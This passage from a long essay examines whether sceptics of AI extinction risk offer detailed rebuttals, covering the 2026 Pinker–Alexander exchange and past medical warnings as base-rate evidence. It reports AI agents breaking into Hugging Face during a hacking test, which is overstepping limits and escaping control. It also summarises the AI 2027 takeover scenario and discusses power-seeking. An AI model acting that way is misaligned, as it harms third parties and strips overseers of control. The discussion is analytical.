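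The believers were also writing more. If, for illustration, there were five detailed rebuttals and 50 long defences before 2023, and there are now 15 and 300, the number of rebuttals has tripled but their share has fallen from 9% to 5%. Someone could find out whether their share has really fallen by collecting everything on the subject, from both sides, in a fixed set of journals, magazines and forums, and having two people grade each piece independently.

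Higher stakes seem to have brought more replies to policies than to the argument. SB 1047 is the clearest case. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote about policy, both in their original essay and in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). In the second, they answer a writer who accepted their view of the economy but thought that cyber and biological risks justified restricting what companies can release, and they argue for making society more resilient instead. The philosophers had the least at stake and stayed closest to the argument, but their papers take years to write and publish, so replies to the events of 2026 may still be coming.

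### Which objections survived the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This made some older objections harder to use, such as the claims that alarming behaviour happens only in toy examples and that designers would notice a problem before it left the laboratory. Marshall, who distrusts much of what the companies say, wrote two months later that AI systems often do things their makers didn't intend, and that they sometimes "cheat".

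The attack is especially awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor. They hold that risks arise when people deploy AI, but METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August 2026 that it happened during a test of the agents' hacking skills. They also hold that controlling AI without aligning it isn't especially hard, but here the controls failed. They could answer that stronger security at Hugging Face, the kind of resilience they recommend, would have kept the agents out. OpenAI did stop the agents, although it didn't work out until 20 July that they were probably responsible for the attack, which began on 11 July. This gives the checkpoints argument some support, but it also shows that a checkpoint can come after the damage.

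No such incident could refute most of the objections circulating that autumn. An attack does not change whether talk of extinction is a distraction, whether the industry has framed the debate, or whether anyone can estimate the probability. Marcus's objection about timing will weaken only if things move faster than he expects. Klainerman's is easier to refute, because a system that kept improving itself without human help would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor planned to finish a book about their account in late 2026, and readers will be able to compare what it says about control with what they wrote before the attack.

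## What happened when a well-known sceptic was pressed to reply in 2026?

Steven Pinker declined to debate but replied in writing, at increasing length. On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done enough calling believers in AI risk "paranoid and preposterous" and should defend his position against someone who would push back. Six days later the online magazine Quillette published Pinker's *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, an eight-minute read. Alexander soon replied with an open letter. On 23 November Quillette published Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a 52-minute read.

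The exchange is a rough test of the idea that unconvinced experts could write detailed rebuttals and mostly don't because nobody asks them.

### Eight years of shorter answers

Pinker had already expressed doubts about AI doomsday scenarios in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. According to *Enlightened concerns of tomorrow*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argued that fear of hypothetical disasters can itself be dangerous, citing the nuclear arms race of the 1960s and the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

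Believers in AI risk answered Pinker almost at once. In *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, Freitas-Groff (2018) replied to his worry that AI safety would draw resources from other problems. He argued that this assumes what it needs to prove, because whether the resources are well spent depends on whether the risk is serious. He added that the many mistaken predictions of the past don't justify dismissing every warning.

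In the summer of 2022 Pinker debated the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson about whether scaling, the practice of making language models larger and training them on more text, would keep making them more intelligent. Pinker mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Some commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* admired his books. One was surprised and saddened that he had debated the subject for years without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence. Another thought he might never have read about it, and wondered what good introductions there were.

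Pinker's tone was harsher in a passage that appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He wrote that discussions of the threat were "unmoored from" evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and the history of technology. He accused believers of starting with a couple of assumptions and adding one dubious assumption after another.

Pinker's whole case was spread across a book, emails that his correspondents published, and other people's blogs. A sceptic whose replies are scattered like this can seem not to have answered the argument even when he has.

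### The argument over debating

Pinker calls formal debates with an audience vote "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He thinks they reduce a complex issue to two sides, reward put-downs, bring out the psychology of dominance and depend on who is in the audience. He had taken part in only one, with Matt Ridley against Malcolm Gladwell and Alain de Botton. Gladwell opened by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. Pinker's side won, but he doesn't think the event enlightened anybody. Alexander had also wanted money bet on the result, and Pinker replied that bets should be on predictions people can check, not on which speaker an audience prefers.

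Alexander agrees that live debates are confrontational and "bad for truth-seeking". He says he proposed one because he considered Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable, and joked that California law forbids duels. He wanted to read Pinker's words back to him on stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence. Pinker later used "Really? Really?" as the heading for the first section of his essay.

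The two men mostly agree about whether debates find the truth, but they disagree about how Pinker had behaved. Alexander accused him of saying, or of promoting others who said, that people fear AI because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that the public should laugh them out of the room. Pinker apologised for any inadvertent offence, denied ever having called Alexander names, and said he admired him. He stood by his view that most of the doomsday scenarios are preposterous, and said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. That distinction is fair, but a remark about believers' lifestyles attacks the person, so the question is whether Pinker made or promoted such remarks, as Alexander claims.

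Other evidence supports Pinker's doubts about audiences. The audience at the Munk debate in 2023 hardly changed its mind, and the people who came to hear Soares at Harvard were far more worried than students at the same university. But a live opponent can repeat a question until he gets an answer, whereas an essayist can ignore it. Readers had complained since at least 2022 that Pinker passed over instrumental convergence, an omission that a persistent questioner could expose. A moderated conversation without a vote would still allow such questioning and avoid most of what Pinker dislikes.

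Bets on checkable predictions would help less than he implies. The Forecasting Research Institute had sceptics and believers look for questions that would settle their disagreement, and even one of the best questions they found would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap between the two groups.

### Is intelligence a single quantity?

Alexander counted four arguments in Pinker's letter and began with the one about the nature of intelligence. Pinker had written that doomsday scenarios treat intelligence as an amount of power, which people extrapolate from animals to dull humans, smart humans and finally a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". He argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and not others, and that it is limited by what it can learn about the world through observation and experiment.

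An earlier version of this argument appears in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, an email exchange between Hanania and Pinker. Hanania suggested that disputes over *g*, the general factor behind IQ scores, had primed people to see intelligence as one real thing on a single scale that covers other species and machines.

Alexander thinks the scale does run that far. Researchers have found a general factor of ability in rats, primates and birds. Across language models, a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores, on tasks from grammar to software engineering. The models that are best at translating also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events.

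But he says his case doesn't depend on this research. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will presumably be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. He expects progress to level off eventually but sees no good reason to think it will stop just short of human ability. He also cites the joke paper about the size of machines that the AI Futures Project cited. People can argue about whether a short, fat man is bigger than a tall, thin one, but a cruise ship is clearly bigger than both.

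Alexander then turns to Pinker's past predictions. In the 2022 debate, Gary Marcus pointed out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't say how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and add another. Alexander predicted that larger models would get past such failures, and by his account Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots couldn't infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and wrote "I doubt it will improve exponentially". GPT-4 could answer the trophy question, and later models have gone far beyond that.

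Pinker had already conceded part of this in his September letter, in which, IT之家 reports, he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become. His view that a mind is a collection of separate skills led him to expect uneven and limited progress, so broad and rapid progress counts against it to some extent. The wrong forecast doesn't refute the view, though, since someone can hold it and still misjudge how fast the skills improve.

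The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it may seem. The models in such comparisons differ greatly in how much data and computing power their developers used, and more of both tends to raise every score at once. The figure therefore shows that models have improved across benchmarks, but not that they must also improve at skills that benchmarks don't measure.

The cruise ship example also does not address the other half of Pinker's argument. A machine that reasons better than any biologist would still have to wait for cells to grow. This limits how fast it could gain power over the physical world and makes a sudden takeover less likely. The limit offers less protection where experiments are cheap and quick, as in programming and computer hacking.

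Pinker returned to the point in November. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), written in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, awards points to both men for their long texts. Robbins gives Pinker a point for calling intelligence "a mechanism, not an elixir", but deducts half of it because he took fifty pages. The phrase restates the position of the September letter. To meet Alexander's evidence, Pinker would need to name an important ability that stops improving as models grow, or explain why the general improvement should end before the models become dangerous. Robbins thinks Alexander also needs to explain what his "smarter than humans" machine would be smarter at.

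The scorecard is meant as a joke and reduces fifty pages to a few paragraphs, so it is a better guide to what the two men argued about than to how well they argued.

### What would the machine want, and who would power it?

The letter also repeated Pinker's objection about a desire to dominate. In Robbins's summary, Alexander's position is that a machine can end up with goals its builders never intended. That doesn't require any lust for power, so Pinker's objection doesn't apply. But Alexander also needs to show that a machine with an unintended goal would seek enough power to endanger everyone, and Thorstad disputes that step.

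The same misunderstanding came up again four days after the November essay, when Pinker appeared on a podcast hosted by Michael Shermer, the professional sceptic who had objected to long chains of events. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) introduces the episode by asking whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. Most believers in AI risk would say that it doesn't, and that a critic has to attack instrumental convergence instead. Two commentators gave the issue its own segment, "Pinker vs. Instrumental Convergence", in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* (Shapira).

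According to Robbins, Pinker is also calm because AI depends on people to make its chips and generate its electricity. Pinker regards this dependence as insurance against an apocalypse, much as Richards and his colleagues did in 2023. Alexander, however, expects people to hand the power over.

The November essay contains a reason to doubt the insurance. Pinker opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, the scenario that Alexander helped write. In it, an AI spends about three months covering prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels, and only then releases biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. By then it no longer needs people to run its power stations. Pinker's point could still hold for as long as people control the supply chain, and it gives them a reason not to automate all of it, though they might not see the danger in time.

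Some of the dispute was about issues outside the two premises of the risk argument, such as whether to care about the suffering of AI systems. Pinker calls such concern "depraved", while Alexander compares people who dismiss it to surgeons who once operated on infants without anaesthetic.

### Odds, dates and remedies

Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three, and says this is higher than Marco Rubio's chance of winning the 2028 Republican nomination. The comparison conveys how large Alexander's estimate is. But the nomination will be settled in two years and people bet on it, whereas nobody could collect on a bet that humanity goes extinct. According to Robbins, Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points", which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to risk estimates.

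He also points out that *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely year for its events, which was then six weeks away, though he acknowledges that the forecasters' median dates were later. If those events don't happen in 2027, that will count against the forecasters' timing, but Carlsmith's six-step argument extends to 2070.

Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than their tone suggests. Robbins observes that both think AI is dangerous, want to regulate it and don't want to ban it. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously. He wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, liability for harm and human control. He also said that he hadn't expected companies to release their products so recklessly, and that many of the people racing to release them came from the community that had warned of the danger. Alexander wants more alignment research,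 limits on computing power and an international agreement to slow down. If alignment research fails, he would permanently ban minds smarter than ours.

Pinker's old worry that fear can do harm matters more here than it did in the argument about intelligence. Someone who believes in a one-in-four chance of extinction can justify drastic policies, and the invasion of Iraq showed that governments can do great damage trying to prevent a danger that doesn't exist. This is a reason to be careful with such estimates, though it isn't evidence that they are too high.

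### Why he wrote

Alexander had named Pinker personally, so Pinker could not leave the reply to a colleague, as the experts in the volunteer's dilemma do. Silence would also have hurt his reputation, because Alexander's post was public, podcasters and debating societies were already offering to host a debate, and Alexander had questioned whether Pinker's conduct suited a leading public intellectual. Quillette then gave Pinker far more space than most magazines would, and published his reply much faster than a philosophy journal could.

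Pinker also had less to do than a newcomer, because he had been making some of these arguments since 2018. The challenge got him to write them out at length in one place. The text is long enough that anyone looking for weaknesses in his case can learn something from what it omits, which was never true of his remarks to journalists.

A public challenge doesn't always lead to a debate. In October 2026 Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate programme about AI risk, invited Marcus Hutchins, the cybersecurity researcher known for finding the switch that slowed the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017. Shapira says in *My Back & Forth with Marcus Hutchins on X* that Hutchins had attributed to him a line he never wrote. Hutchins said he would "sooner watch paint dry", blocked Shapira, and later said he had better things to do than debate how to stop an "imaginary god machine". Another security expert,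 Zack Korman, had gone on the programme a few weeks earlier to argue that humanity would survive. Three cases are too few to show how often pressure produces an answer, and other challenges may have gone unnoticed because the person challenged ignored them.

Pinker is also an unusual sceptic, because he writes bestselling books, is used to public quarrels, and had a public position on AI to defend. A young machine learning researcher who has never said anything about extinction wouldn't lose any reputation by ignoring a post on X, and probably couldn't get a magazine to publish a 52-minute essay.

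Pinker is an expert on language and the mind, which gives his doubts about a single scale of intelligence some authority. A psychologist may well have thought harder about that question than most engineers. But much of the remaining dispute is about how training shapes a system's goals, whether tests would reveal bad ones, and whether safeguards would hold for a system more capable than the people who designed the safeguards. The people who train AI systems would be better placed to answer those questions, and we can't tell from Pinker's essay what they would write if pressed as hard.

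## What became of earlier warnings that were ignored?

A forum user who worried about AI largely because the counterarguments seemed so poor wanted to know how far to trust that feeling. The user asked which arguments people had ridiculed in the past without a good reply, and whether those arguments had turned out to be true. Others recalled evolution, germ theory and plate tectonics, which people once mocked and later accepted, and phlogiston and cold fusion, which failed. These examples can't settle the question, because users listed only the ones they happened to remember, and most weren't warnings.

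A better approach is to check whether particular warnings were right and whether experts of the time answered them in detail. There are examples of all four combinations.

| Warning | Was it right? | Did experts answer it in detail? |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors carry childbed fever on their hands (1847) | Yes | Yes, within three years |
| The contraceptive pill can cause heart attacks (1963) | Yes | No, and confirmation took seven years |
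| The MMR vaccine may cause autism (1998) | No | Yes, from the following year |
| The drug nitrofurantoin can cause a type of anaemia (1963) | Probably not | No |

The examples all come from medicine, because doctors publish their suspicions in dated journals and somebody can check years later what happened.

### Was Semmelweis ignored?

Ignaz Semmelweis is the usual example of someone who was right but whom experts ignored. He worked at a maternity clinic in Vienna where many women died of childbed fever, an infection that follows birth. He concluded that medical staff were carrying decaying matter from the morgue on their hands, and from the end of May 1847 he made staff disinfect them with a chlorine solution.

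Semmelweis's discovery did meet silence at first. A medical editor, Ferdinand von Hebra, announced it in December 1847 and again the following April, and asked the directors of maternity hospitals to report whether their results agreed. Kadar and Croft (2020), in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected*, know of no response to either announcement. According to The New York Review of Books, Semmelweis was partly to blame, because he left it to friends and colleagues to spread the news and didn't write up his findings. Hebra also used a poor baseline. He compared a death rate of 18% before the chlorine with 2.45% after it, but the 18% came from two unusually bad months. In the three months before those, also without chlorine, the rate had been between 1% and 4%.

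The silence ended in 1848, when Levy, an obstetrician in Copenhagen, published his doubts about Semmelweis's doctrine. In April 1849 Friedrich Wieger, a Strasbourg obstetrician who had visited the clinic, published its yearly death rates, which had fallen from more than 7% in 1840–46 to 1.27% in 1848. An editorial in a Paris medical journal responded to Wieger's figures by objecting that the doctrine "does not follow logically from these facts". It argued that epidemics of childbed fever rose and fell by themselves, so something else could have caused the improvement. Semmelweis's chief, Johann Klein, rejected the evidence for the same reason, and Kadar and Croft think this was the main objection in Europe.

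The editorial comes close to a detailed rebuttal by the standard used for replies to the AI risk argument. The editor accepted the figures, identified the step that failed and gave a reason that others could check. He argued that the doctrine was unproven, not that it was completely wrong, much as Thorstad does about power-seeking AI. His point was fair, but Semmelweis was right that clean hands would save lives.

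Wieger's article also contained some evidence against the objection. Before Semmelweis arrived, the authorities had made the clinic swap wards with a neighbouring one that had far fewer deaths, and the high death rate had moved with the clinic. This suggested that something the staff did was causing the deaths, though not necessarily that their hands were responsible. Semmelweis tried to answer the objection with experiments on rabbits, but he might have done better to publish his results.

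The Paris editorial appeared only after Wieger had printed figures that somebody could dispute. This fits the pattern of Chalmers's article, whose precise argument drew precise replies.

Answering a warning once can also become a reason to stop thinking about it. In *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine*, Sinclair (1909) writes that when Semmelweis wrote to Levy in 1858, Levy referred him to his own 1848 publication. Semmelweis replied that he wanted to know what Levy believed now, after ten more years of experience. The Copenhagen staff were still relying on ordinary cleanliness and seldom used chlorine.

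### Right, but nobody checked for years

In 1963 three doctors suggested in The Lancet that the contraceptive pill had caused a heart attack. *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (Venning, 1982) followed up this and other first reports from that year. Researchers took seven years to confirm the danger, and the medical profession didn't generally accept it until 13 years after the report, when controlled studies had come out.

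The delay had little to do with the quality of the warning. People who have never taken the pill also have heart attacks, so a few cases among users could not prove that the pill was the cause. Only a large comparison of users with non-users could settle the question. The doctors had reported an observation, so sceptics had no chain of reasoning to rebut.

Most drug warnings also receive no detailed evaluation. In *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024) traced 56 newly suspected side effects of 24 drugs, which researchers had found by looking for unusual patterns in reports from doctors and patients. Other papers had cited the warnings a median of seven times, but Loke and colleagues found no detailed evaluation of any of them. In an earlier, similar project, 52 of 63 published case reports had received no detailed evaluation almost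 six years later, and controlled studies had supported only three.

So drug warnings normally go without a good counterargument. The closest thing to a rebuttal was a later study that found no link between antiviral drugs and adverse birth outcomes, after a warning that the drugs might cause miscarriage. Some of the other 55 warnings are probably true and many are probably false, but Loke and colleagues found no study that confirmed or refuted any of them. If true and false warnings go unanswered about equally often, the lack of a rebuttal doesn't help us tell which are true.

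Few people outside medicine have heard of these warnings, while the AI risk argument is now famous. Silence about a famous argument is more informative, but the AI risk argument was not yet famous in 2012, when Karnofsky struggled to find even a concise statement of it.

### Wrong, and answered quickly

In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and his co-authors published a study of 12 children in The Lancet that suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism. Critics answered with evidence rather than just calling the idea absurd. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* lists a series of large studies, the first from 1999, that found no link, and several reviews that found serious flaws in the studies supporting one. In 2004 ten of the Lancet study's authors withdrew their support for its findings.

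The experts had good reasons to reply. British parents were refusing the vaccine, so leaving the claim unanswered would have done immediate harm, and researchers could test it by comparing vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones. For most of its history, the AI risk argument didn't lead people to refuse anything, and researchers had no comparable way to test it.

Experts may also answer quickly when they are the ones who raised the alarm. During the development of the first nuclear weapons, some physicists worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and others did the calculations and concluded that it wouldn't. To most people the danger would have sounded ridiculous, and nearly everyone able to check it was working on the bomb. But the physicists could at least test their worry with a calculation, and no comparable calculation exists for whether a trained AI system will seek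 power.

Officials sometimes accept a warning and ignore the sceptics. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a strain of flu that resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the entire American population. "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution," he said. Meanwhile two researchers in England gave the virus to six volunteers. Four became mildly ill, and the researchers concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely and mass vaccination unnecessary.

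The scientists running the American programme reportedly knew of this result, which came from a very small study of six volunteers, and carried on. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when reports of a rare neurological disease among them led officials to suspend the programme, and the epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision to vaccinate was an obvious mistake, given the number of people a real pandemic could have killed, but they think officials should have discussed the dissenting views more openly. Some of the scientists Ford consulted felt he had already made up his mind.

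### Wrong, and never answered

A doctor reported that a patient had developed a type of anaemia after taking nitrofurantoin in 1963. The drug was a plausible cause because it is chemically related to one that does cause the disease. But Venning found no further reports in the next 18 years and could conclude that the report was a false alarm without anyone having written a rebuttal.

The lack of new cases was good evidence against the warning, because doctors who saw more such patients would probably have reported some of them. We can't learn anything about the drug from the lack of a rebuttal, which only shows how doctors spent their time.

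Bertrand Russell's warning about nuclear weapons is closer to the AI risk argument. During the Cold War he argued that humanity faced one of three outcomes: extinction, a return to barbarism, or a single world government. A forum user who looked for published replies from the period couldn't find any, though a more thorough search might. Decades later, none of the three has happened. Russell left out a long, uneasy stand-off between armed states, and readers who found his argument convincing may have failed to think of it.

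Cappelen and his co-authors also present a list as complete when they ask optimists to choose among four stories of survival. Their list covers far more possibilities than Russell's did, but his example shows how hard it is to notice a missing item in advance.

There are also reasons to be cautious about calling Russell wrong. Nuclear weapons still exist, so the danger hasn't passed. Some people think fear of nuclear war helped prevent one, and if they are right, Russell and others like him were useful because they helped stop the war they predicted. A warning that people act on can later look like a false alarm, which makes any count of past warnings harder to interpret.

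### Which warnings people remember

People looking back on past warnings will mostly recall those that came true. If one in 20 ridiculed warnings is right, and people remember half of the right ones but only 1% of the wrong ones, then about 72% of the ridiculed warnings they remember will be right. They could sincerely conclude that ridicule suggests a warning is right, even though 95% of ridiculed warnings are wrong.

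Early warnings can look more reliable when a study starts from dangers that proved real than when it follows every warning forward. Venning's *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III* (1983) began with 18 important side effects that doctors already knew to be real and traced how they were discovered. The first alert was almost always a single doctor's report of one or a few cases. Venning's 1982 paper instead followed all the first reports of suspected side effects from 1963, and 12 of the 19 that lacked good evidence at the time were still unconfirmed.

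Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they remember only the false alarms. In the 2023 Munk debate, LeCun answered Bengio by recalling that Socrates thought writing would ruin people's memories, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and that people once believed train passengers couldn't breathe at 50 kilometres an hour.

The technologies LeCun named all turned out well, which is why people still use them and find the old fears funny. People who said that airships were too dangerous for mass transport were right, and nobody puts them on a list like his. His examples show that experts and institutions can fear harmless things, but not how often a fear of something new is mistaken.

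### Three attempts at a count

The European Environment Agency published the best-known collection of past warnings, *Late lessons from early warnings*, in 2001. In every case it covers, somebody gave an early warning and the authorities failed to act, so the collection can't show what share of all such warnings turn out to be right. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precautions but received no suitable ones.

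Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap in the second volume, drawing on their 2007 paper with Krayer von Krauss, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. The three had searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They found 88, most of them from a few books by critics of regulation, and checked each against scientific reviews. Only four met their definition of a false alarm.

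| Their verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| No authority ever regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin and cancer in people |

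Much of this result comes from the definition of a false alarm. The warning must have led to regulation, and later evidence must have shown with at least 67% confidence that the activity didn't pose the suspected risk. The MMR scare therefore doesn't count, although it was plainly wrong. Among the real risks and the four false alarms, 88% of the warnings were right. Counting the 11 unregulated cases as false too, which is probably too harsh, lowers the figure to 65%. Both figures leave out the 32 uncertain cases, more than a third of the sample.

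Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the criteria for a real risk were too loose because, for example, they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and took disputed statistical associations as proof of harm. He argued that such criteria can classify even a non-existent risk as real, which would explain why so few false alarms turned up. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but remain confident that genuine false alarms are rare.

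They go further and say that false alarms are few compared with warnings that people wrongly ignored. Their evidence can't support that comparison, and nobody has drawn both groups from the same set of warnings. The ignored warnings come from a book whose editors chose them because they had been ignored, and the false alarms come from lists compiled for a different purpose.

One explanation offered for the shortage is that some companies recruited scientists and media experts to deny risks or spread doubt about them, whether or not the risks were real. Leaked documents and other evidence show that this happened. Some warnings may therefore have drawn prompt, expert replies because they were right and threatened a company's profits. The existence of a rebuttal is weak evidence against a warning if a company paid for the rebuttal.

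The second attempt, by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, used a better sample. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, he took 31 public controversies about health and technology from 1948 to 1971 from an earlier researcher's list and judged them with a generation's hindsight. He found that 18 of the warnings (58%) were valid and 13 were not. Even if the 31 cases were a random sample, the true share could be from about 40% to 75%.

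Mazur also looked for early signs that would have distinguished the true warnings from the false ones. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more than twice as often as those from government officials or campaigners. Warnings that arrived on their own were right more often than those that arrived amid other health scares. In Mazur's cases, warnings whose sources or reporters worked hard for attention were as likely to be right as the rest, which is a reason not to dismiss talk of extinction as hype.

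These signs have exceptions. Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* warned about the pesticide DDT, had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and a citizen, and the public had just lived through other alarms. Others may also disagree with Mazur's verdicts. *Resources* describes a 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries as a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner list it among the uncertain cases.

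The third attempt, Venning's 1982 study, has the best design because he picked the warnings by publication date, regardless of what became of them. Of 47 case reports from 1963, 28 were convincing when they appeared, for instance because the reaction had returned when the patient took the drug again. The other 19 needed checking, and 18 years later researchers had confirmed seven of them (37%). Some of the remaining 12 may also be true, because they concern very rare reactions, or common problems such as hair loss whose causes are hard to establish.

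### Is there a base rate for ridiculed arguments?

No study yet gives a numerical answer to the forum user's question. The nearest figures are Mazur's 58% and Venning's 37%, but neither sample consists of ideas that most experts laughed at. Mazur's warnings had become public controversies, so they had not been ignored. Venning's came from doctors writing in leading journals, whose editors had already rejected some suspicions as worthless. I expect ridiculed ideas to do worse on average, since experts are often right about which ideas are silly.

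A better sample would be difficult to collect in practice. To know whether a warning was right, somebody usually has to investigate it, and an investigation tends to produce the detailed reply that was missing. We are therefore least likely to know whether a warning was true if it never got a reply. Loke and colleagues can say that nearly all of their 56 warnings seem to have gone untested, but not how many were true.

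Researchers could get around this by collecting every warning of disaster published in certain journals and newspapers in, say, 1960. People who didn't know the outcomes would rate how much ridicule each warning drew and how detailed the replies were, and others would then judge which warnings had come true. This would apply Venning's method to a wider subject. It would still leave out warnings that no editor would print, which may include the most ridiculed ones.

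Even a good figure for ordinary dangers would have limited use for judging warnings of extinction. If one of those warnings had come true, nobody would be here to count it, so anyone alive to check would see only failed predictions. The record still has some value, because many disasters would leave survivors who remember the warning, as two of Russell's three outcomes would have done.

The forum user also relied on a personal judgement that the counterarguments were bad. Scott Alexander describes a problem with such judgements in Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019). He says that if somebody showed him a good argument that mainstream historians were wrong about the early Bronze Age, he would agree that it made sense but refuse to change his mind. If he finds false arguments as convincing as true ones, then finding an argument convincing gives him no evidence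 that it is true. One of his examples of a crank writes books about Venus being a comet. This is evidently Immanuel Velikovsky, whose theories of ancient catastrophes most scientists scorned.

Alexander's policy is sensible for an outsider to a settled subject, and it applies to replies as well as arguments, since someone who can't tell a good theory of the Bronze Age from a bad one can't reliably judge a rebuttal either. The policy is harder to follow on AI, where specialists disagree and there is no mainstream view to fall back on.

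*The failure of counter-arguments argument*, a forum post, attributes 30% of the strength of the AI risk argument to the argument itself and 70% to the failure of the counterarguments. The historical cases give little support for putting so much weight on the replies. Semmelweis was right even though the Paris editor had a good objection to him, and none of Russell's three outcomes has happened so far, though nobody seems to have had a good objection to them.
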